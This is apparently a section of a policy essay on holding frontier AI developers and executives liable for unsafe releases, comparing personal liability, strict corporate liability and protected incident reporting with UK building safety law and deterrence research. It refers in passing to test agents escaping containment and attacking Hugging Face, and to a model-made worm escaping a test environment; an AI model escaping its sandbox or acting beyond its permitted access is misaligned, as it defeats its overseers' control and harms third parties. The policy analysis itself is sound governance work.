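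A more recent example is the Uber test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car was driving itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that it had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but had not identified her correctly. Uber had the car's emergency braking disabled whenever the computer was driving, and relied on the safety driver to intervene. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

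Vasquez was at fault, but the people who had disabled the automatic braking and decided to put only one person in the car had more control over the danger, and none of them was charged.

OpenAI could have produced a similar result under a badly designed rule. If the law had required OpenAI to name a person responsible for each test, the company could have named the engineer on the night shift, who would have been watching 1,200 agents on a screen with no say over the model, the containment or the restart. After the attack, the company could have dismissed the engineer, told the regulator that it had dealt with the person responsible, and run the next test in the same way.

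The reply to Elish is that a duty should fall on someone with the authority and resources to carry it out. Before the law makes a person answerable for a test, the company should have to show that this person can stop it, receives the relevant warnings, and has enough time, staff and money to act on them. A head of research who controlled the budget and the schedule would meet these conditions, but a night-shift engineer would not. British financial regulators already take roughly this approach to senior managers.

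Junior staff should still have some duties. An engineer who sees agents leaving a test environment should have to report it, just as a building designer must report a dangerous detail in a neighbouring part of the project. This is fair because the engineer can choose whether to report. What happens next depends on people with more power, so they should have the duty to act on the report.

Senior managers can still deliberately avoid learning about problems. A head of research might tell the team to report only "significant" problems without defining the word. An AI law could require the named manager to set up a reporting system and look for dangers, as the principal contractor and principal designer must on a tower, and treat a failure to receive obvious warnings as a breach of that manager's own duty. The night-shift engineer should also have the power to pause a test immediately, and only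 the named manager should be able to restart it, with written reasons.

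## Whether personal liability deters unsafe releases

A manager who has signed a release decision is easy to identify after an accident, but the signature makes an accident less likely only if the threat of a penalty changes what the manager does beforehand. There is little direct evidence that it does, and most of that evidence comes from outside AI.

### A model of the decision

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated an offender as someone who weighs the likely gain from a crime against the likely punishment. Applied to an AI release, a person holds back when

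p × L > G

G is what the person gains by releasing the model now instead of waiting for more tests. L is what they would lose if penalised, including liberty and reputation. The probability of a penalty, p, is the chance that the release causes serious harm, multiplied by the chance that a court or regulator then penalises this particular person.

In an invented example, an executive owns £500 million of shares, and an early launch would raise their value by 2%. An engineer owns no shares but will get a bonus for approving the model on time.

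| | Executive | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing now (G) | £10 million | £20,000 |
| Cost of a penalty (L) | £200 million | £2 million |
| Chance of serious harm | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of a penalty after harm, with no named person | 5% | 1% |
| Expected penalty, with no named person | £200,000 | £400 |
| Chance of a penalty after harm, for a named person | 60% | 60% |
| Expected penalty, for a named person | £2.4 million | £24,000 |

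If no one is named as legally responsible, neither of them has a financial reason to delay the release. Even if disaster were certain, the executive would have no such reason, because the expected penalty would only equal the gain from releasing.

Naming the person responsible for a decision raises the chance of a penalty because an investigator no longer has to work out whose job it was. In this example, that is enough to make the engineer wait, but the executive would still release the model unless the chance of harm exceeded about 8%.

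That is bad for safety because the executive, unlike the engineer, can usually stop a release. A company could improve it by giving the final decision to a senior manager whose pay does not depend on the launch, so that even a modest expected penalty outweighs the manager's gain from releasing.

The model leaves out conscience, which stops many people from endangering others regardless of the law. It also assumes people judge risks accurately. An executive who wrongly believed the chance of harm was one in 1,000 would put the expected penalty at £120,000, and only better information, for example from an outside evaluator, would correct the mistake.

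### When a team shares the penalty

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström studied teams in which nobody can observe how much effort each member makes. He proved that if the members divide their entire joint result among themselves, no division gives all of them the right incentive. Each member would have to bear the full effect of their own carelessness, which is impossible because their shares must add up to 100%.

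A fine split among a team can give each engineer too little reason to prevent harm. For example, ten engineers might have to split a £1 million fine equally if their model causes harm. One of them could spend another week on testing, which would cut the chance of harm by five percentage points but cost that engineer £15,000 in lost bonus. The extra week would reduce the team's expected fine by £50,000, but the engineer's share by only £5,000. That is less than the lost bonus, so the engineer skips the extra week. The other nine have the same reason to skip theirs.

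Holmström's solution was to make every member pay the full loss if the result falls short, with an outsider keeping the surplus. Each engineer would then face the whole £1 million, so the extra week of testing would be worth doing. But after an accident the rule would also ruin nine people who might have been careful, which is hard to accept in a legal system that punishes fault.

Courts do not divide a prison sentence among defendants, so two guilty directors can each receive two years. But the threat of prison deters less when ten people could be charged and each expects prosecutors to pick somebody else. Making one named person legally responsible removes that expectation for them, but it may make the other nine less careful, so they should keep a duty to report dangers.

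### Who actually pays

A fine has little effect on someone whose employer pays it. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, a company cannot reimburse a director for a criminal fine, a regulator's penalty, or the cost of defending a criminal case that ends in conviction. It can cover many damages claims by outsiders and buy the director insurance. These limits do not expressly cover junior staff, but the Financial Conduct Authority forbids financial firms from paying the fines it imposes on any employee.

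American law gives executives more protection. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where a company may reimburse an officer even for a criminal fine if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. The company may also buy insurance for its officers against liabilities it could not reimburse itself.

If the executive in the example faced a £50 million fine instead of prison, naming them would create an expected penalty of £600,000. If the company and its insurer covered 90% of the fine, the executive's expected penalty would fall to £60,000.

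Insurers could make up for this by insisting on safe conduct, but they may not. For *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), the American law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who worked in directors' insurance and found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered.

An insurer cannot undo a prison sentence, a cancelled registration or a ban on running a company, although a rich employer could partly compensate someone for a ban. An executive who is already wealthy would probably fear a ban from the frontier AI industry more than any fine.

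### Punishment, inspection and publicity

*What Works?* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, combined the results of 58 studies of corporate crime. It found no consistent deterrent effect from new laws or from punishment alone. Regular inspections that included advice looked more promising, and combinations of measures had the clearest effect. Many of the studies concerned familiar offences such as pollution, so the findings apply best to an AI developer's routine duties, such as isolating test systems and reporting incidents.

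In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on ordinary crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that a higher chance of getting caught deters people, whereas making long prison sentences longer adds little. Raising the maximum sentence for an AI offence from two years to ten would therefore probably deter less than giving a regulator enough staff to discover the offence.

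The best evidence on inspection comes from California, where the workplace safety regulator inspected some firms in dangerous industries at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared these firms with similar ones that the regulator could have chosen. Injury rates at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the others. Because the selection was random, the inspections are the most likely cause.

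In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson later studied the federal regulator's press releases about safety violations. A single release improved compliance at neighbouring firms in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would have. Publicity costs very little and can reach people who have never met an inspector.

None of these studies isolates the effect of making an individual liable. They also concern events common enough for managers to learn from their own experience or a competitor's. AI executives cannot learn from experience how likely a catastrophe is to lead to a conviction, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no working court. Penalties for smaller, more frequent failures, such as leaving a dangerous test connected to the internet, would let people see the law enforced before a catastrophe happened.

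### The cost of caution

Liability can also make people take precautions that help nobody. Doctors call this defensive medicine, and it is hard to measure because nearly every doctor works under some threat of a lawsuit.

In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied the American military in years when active-duty patients could not sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital. Their relatives could sue over treatment there, and both groups could sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Some patients also moved to civilian care because hospitals on military bases closed, not because of their health. Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. They called the evidence suggestive.

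The result from military hospitals probably understates how much fear of a personal penalty can change behavior. When relatives sued over a patient's care, the government paid any damages, although a claim could still affect the doctor's record. An AI manager who risked prison might be much more cautious and, for example, make a chatbot refuse to discuss chest pain. People who could not easily see a doctor would then lose useful advice.

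But the study gives little reason to reject extra safety tests on frontier models. Hospitals treat so many patients that Frakes and Gruber could check whether they did worse, but nobody can make the same check for a catastrophe that has never happened. A 5% rise in costs would be worth accepting to avoid one. The risk of waste is greatest where a precaution restricts ordinary use, so a law should specify the dangers that managers must guard against.

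### Prosecutions so far

British courts have punished individuals for dangerous building work for many years, often mildly. On 7 January 2026, a court fined a construction director £10,800 under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, the model for the officer clause in the Building Safety Act 2022 (HSE, *Director and company fined after failing to comply with enforcement notices*, 2026). In September 2025, a builder received a 13-month suspended sentence after a house collapsed and injured three workers (HSE, *Builder sentenced after house collapse injures three workers*). HSE publicises such cases as a warning to others. A director can't estimate the chance of being caught from these cases alone, because they leave out people who did something equally dangerous and weren't caught.

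The clearest case under the 2022 reforms is Steve Figg, an Essex builder. A couple paid him £44,000 for work that began in October 2023 and left their house at risk of collapse. A loose pile of blocks behind the plasterboard was holding up a steel beam. Figg had also failed to do what the council's compliance notices required.

On 23 April 2026 a judge gave Figg a 12-month prison sentence, suspended for two years, according to 6 Pump Court's *BBC News Front Page “We paid our builder £44k – then he had us arrested”* (2026), an account by the prosecuting barrister's chambers. The judge also imposed a curfew and a two-year ban on doing such work as a principal contractor, and ordered Figg to pay the couple £85,000. The chambers list 12 charges, while Thurrock Nub News (2026) reported 22 breaches.

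Two of the charges, brought under the dutyholder rules, were that Figg failed to plan and manage the work as principal contractor and lacked the competence to do it. The case shows that prosecutors can charge an individual with breaching these duties without relying on an officer clause.

Building Engineer's *Builder sentenced for BSA breaches* called the builder's punishment one of the first custodial sentences under the stronger law. The judge said Parliament had added imprisonment because "fines alone were not a sufficient deterrent". This explains why Parliament changed the law but does not show that the threat of prison deters breaches.

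The same council had prosecuted another builder under the older penalties. According to Basildon Council, a court ordered that builder in October 2024 to pay £40,000 in fines and £45,000 in compensation, plus costs and a surcharge. The total was about £96,000, slightly more than Figg's compensation order, so the new law made its difference through the threat of prison rather than through larger payments.

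No official count of prosecutions under the Act appears to exist. When asked about prosecutions over electrical work in January 2026, a minister said that neither the housing ministry nor the Ministry of Justice held enforcement figures for separate parts of the building regulations (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, *Electrical Safety*, 2026). Kingsley Napley had found no prosecution of an officer under section 161 by October 2025.

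The Building Safety Regulator has also issued few of the notices that can lead to a prosecution. In 2025 it issued one compliance notice and two stop notices for building work, with three more of each in draft, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Buildings* (2026). Inside Housing reported that the regulator's stated reasons to prosecute include a death, repeated breaches, ignoring a notice and deliberately supplying false information. With so few notices, a contractor could reasonably think prosecution unlikely.

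The regulator can act faster when it wants to prevent harm. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, in 2025 it obtained an emergency injunction that stopped people from occupying a higher-risk building with suspected fire safety defects. An AI regulator would need a similar power to stop a release without first proving anyone guilty.

Delay weakens deterrence further. Figg was sentenced two and a half years after the work began, but that case involved one builder's visibly bad work for one household. Cases over large accidents take longer. Four workers died in 2016 when a boiler house collapsed at Didcot A power station, and five people and two companies were charged a decade later, according to The Construction Index's *After a decade, Didcot charges brought*. Lawyers expect similar difficulty over Grenfell Tower because there are many possible defendants and the chains of responsibility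 are complicated (Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial*).

A ten-year wait for the penalty would undo the deterrent effect of naming the engineer in the example. If the engineer discounts a penalty by 5% for each year of delay, the expected penalty falls from £24,000 to about £15,000, which is less than the bonus. The delay after a catastrophe involving a frontier model would be closer to the delay after Didcot than to the one in the case of Figg's extension.

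### Conduct since the reforms

No published study has measured the effect of the Act's personal penalties on behaviour. The Building Safety Regulator told a House of Lords committee in September 2025 that evaluations of its checks on occupied buildings were at an early stage and that initial results were generally positive.

The Health and Safety Executive objected to 57% of planning applications for tall residential buildings in 2022, 35% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. Designers were evidently correcting more fire safety problems before they applied. But the planning checks began in 2021, before the Act, and new guidance on second staircases removed a common reason for objections. The improvement supports early outside scrutiny, and crediting it to the threat of prison would be a mistake.

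Owners of occupied towers have performed much worse. By 29 August 2025 the regulator had assessed 346 applications for the certificate that shows an owner is meeting its safety duties, and had refused 268. Some owners had not properly assessed their building's risks, and a few had not considered structural failure at all. Owners could already face up to two years in prison for a breach that put residents in serious danger. That threat had not been enough to make most of these owners ready for assessment, although a refusal does not prove a crime and the regulator had started with the tallest buildings and those with particular risks.

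Professional discipline seems a more immediate prospect than prosecution. Between April 2024 and September 2025, more than 140 concerns about building control professionals met the regulator's criteria for investigation, in a profession with about 4,200 registered inspectors. The regulator had closed about 80 of these cases. This is consistent with the wider research, which suggests that frequent, moderate enforcement deters people more than severe penalties that are rarely imposed.

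Some people respond to a strict rule by avoiding it. Government Business' *Does anyone really care about building safety?* reports that the Fire Brigades Union condemned a decision to make a planned block in south London 30 centimetres shorter, which put it just below the 18-metre threshold for higher-risk buildings. Such a decision may be legal. An AI developer could similarly keep a training run just below a limit on computing power.

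### Making the company pay

The main alternative to personal liability is strict liability for companies, which doesn't require identifying a culprit. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes it for companies that develop frontier AI. Strict liability already applies to people who use dynamite or keep tigers, because those activities are dangerous even when people are careful.

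Weil thinks negligence law is too narrow. After a road accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the journey was worth the risk. A developer that had run all the usual tests would probably escape liability if a criminal bypassed the model's safeguards, even if its engineers had expected this to happen. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay, so it would have a reason to delay a model that would still be unsafe after the usual tests.

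Strict liability also affects executives through their shares. If the executive in the example owns 0.5% of a company worth £100 billion, a £20 billion damages bill would cost them £100 million. With a 2% chance of disaster, the expected loss is £2 million, close to the £2.4 million threat from naming them. Nobody has to find out who made the decision. The engineer, who owns no shares, faces no new threat.

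Bankruptcy limits this deterrent. A company cannot pay more than it has, so the executive cannot lose more than the £500 million stake, however many people die. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) conclude in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that lawsuits therefore cannot give a company enough reason to avoid the largest harms. They would use lawsuits to support safety regulation, and would prefer regulation if lawmakers could choose only one.

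Evidence from industrial pollution suggests that companies take less care when someone else will bear the loss. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions from those subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they spent less on preventing pollution.

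Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk. How well this deters developers depends on how often such near misses occur. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe and a developer can pay at most £10 billion each time, the penalties could reflect a catastrophe costing up to £10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be £100 billion, which Weil accepts would be too little to deter the most extreme risks.

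The attack on Hugging Face would be an obvious candidate for these damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues described a similar case two years earlier, in which a model creates a computer worm that escapes from a company's test environment. But a court would have to estimate how much worse the attack could have been, and Weil admits that researchers still need to develop reliable methods for doing so.

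The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a model bill on strict liability in July 2026. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and capable of catastrophic harm. It defines such harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The total can build up over 12 months, so the bill would apply if a covered model's medical advice killed 100 patients in separate incidents during that time. It would not cover a narrow tool built only for medical use.

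Only frontier developers would be liable. Deployers, universities and ordinary users would be exempt, and a developer could not use a contract to make its customers cover its losses. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to their contributions. This is a good answer to the problem of many hands, because the victim would be paid first, and companies with lawyers and records would argue over the shares afterwards.

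The bill would do little about near misses. The published accounts of the Hugging Face attack describe no deaths and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would probably have owed nothing under the bill. Weil's proposal is better suited to near misses, but the bill is easier for a court to apply.

Strict liability is hardest to justify for open-weight models. Under the bill, the developer of such a model would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or altered version for five years after release. Weil argues that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, customers will pay enough to cover the liability. That argument fails when the developer gives the model away, because users such as small hospitals pay nothing towards the liability. The bill could therefore discourage the release of some free models whose benefits exceed their risks.

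*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes reducing developers' liability rather than adding to it. A developer could choose to have a government-authorised private body certify that it met a higher standard of care, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. This reward is attractive because it is immediate and fairly certain, unlike a penalty after a disaster.

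But several private bodies would compete for developers' business, as approved inspectors once competed for builders'. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and English experience suggests they would need to be strong. The protection would also not apply to an attack by a developer's own test agents, because no customer would have misused them.

### The case for holding executives liable

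In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026) thinks companies can too easily treat penalties as a business expense. Tsetis points out that an AI executive can be personally liable for misstating revenue to investors but can make a dangerous decision about a model without the same risk. Tsetis co-founded the hair growth supplement company Nutrafol and now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

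Tsetis would hold executives responsible for knowingly releasing a seriously risky system, underfunding their safety teams, ignoring those teams' warnings or hiding problems from regulators and the public, but not for every failure. Tsetis leaves open whether the consequences should be civil or criminal. Most of these cases would fit an English-style officer clause, provided the company had first broken a specific safety duty.

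The argument relies on Tsetis's own experience. A checklist set out what the company had to test, but personal liability made its leader worry about what the list missed and want to hear about problems early. This is plausible, and a fine on the company may not have the same effect. But it is the recollection of one successful founder, who cannot know how the company would have behaved without the threat of personal liability.

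The wider supplement industry falls under the same federal food and drug law that the Supreme Court applied to executives in *Dotterweich* and *Park*. Prosecutors in those cases did not have to prove that the executives took part in the violations. Yet Jenna Tucker and colleagues (2018) counted 776 supplements in which American regulators had found unapproved drug ingredients between 2007 and 2016. The problem might have been worse without personal liability, but a strict rule evidently does not stop dangerous products when sellers expect to avoid prosecution.

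Tsetis's investments could bias the argument in either direction. Tsetis has a stake in companies whose leaders would be personally liable, but also believes this liability would increase public trust, which would help those companies.

The strongest reason to add personal liability is that it still deters directors when the company has nothing left to lose. A bankrupt company has no financial reason to limit further damage, but its directors can still go to prison. Strict liability covers accidents for which no individual deserves blame, so the two rules work better together than as alternatives. Neither would restrain someone who thought a disaster impossible, so a frontier developer would still need an outside check before its riskiest decisions.

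### Incidents that stay hidden

A personal penalty can deter executives from disclosing harm as well as from releasing unsafe models. The named executive in the example faces an expected penalty of £2.4 million before a release. Once the model has caused serious harm, the executive has a 60% chance of losing £200 million, so the expected penalty rises to £120 million. If only a few colleagues know what happened, the executive has a strong reason to keep them quiet.

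Strict liability gives the company a similar motive to hide incidents, and Weil's damages for near misses would penalise those that are easiest to hide. Liability based on what a manager knew can also discourage people from looking for problems. Anthropic found three unnoticed intrusions only when it reviewed its tests after the Hugging Face attack, and a company that feared prosecution might have preferred not to check.

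Denmark shows how much fear of punishment can suppress reporting. In 2001 it passed a law that required air traffic controllers to report safety incidents but protected them from punishment for most honest mistakes, though not for gross negligence or sabotage. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year, according to Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003). More frequent mistakes could not explain such a large rise, so most of these incidents must previously have gone unreported.

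England has begun something similar for buildings. Besides the compulsory reports from principal designers and contractors, a voluntary scheme now lets people report safety concerns to the regulator confidentially, according to its chief inspector's testimony in the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). The scheme is too new to tell whether people trust it.

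The evidence for protected reporting should carry over to AI testing better than most of the other evidence, because near misses in AI testing are frequent enough for people to learn from. An engineer who accidentally leaves a test connected to the internet, notices an agent escaping and reports it within a day should not be prosecuted for the mistake. The executive who approved the test should get weaker protection. Prompt reporting could reduce the executive's penalty, but a full pardon would let someone take a reckless risk and confess only if it went wrong.

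Hiding an incident should be a separate offence. British safety law already punishes people who withhold information from an investigation. In August 2026 a building company and its director appeared in court over a dangerous home extension, and the director's offences included failing to give an inspector relevant information, according to HSE's *Building company and director fined after botched extension put family’s lives at risk*.

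Such an offence works best when the executive cannot control who reports an escape. If every engineer who sees one can report it directly to the regulator without fear of punishment, an executive who wants to hide it has to count on the whole team staying silent.
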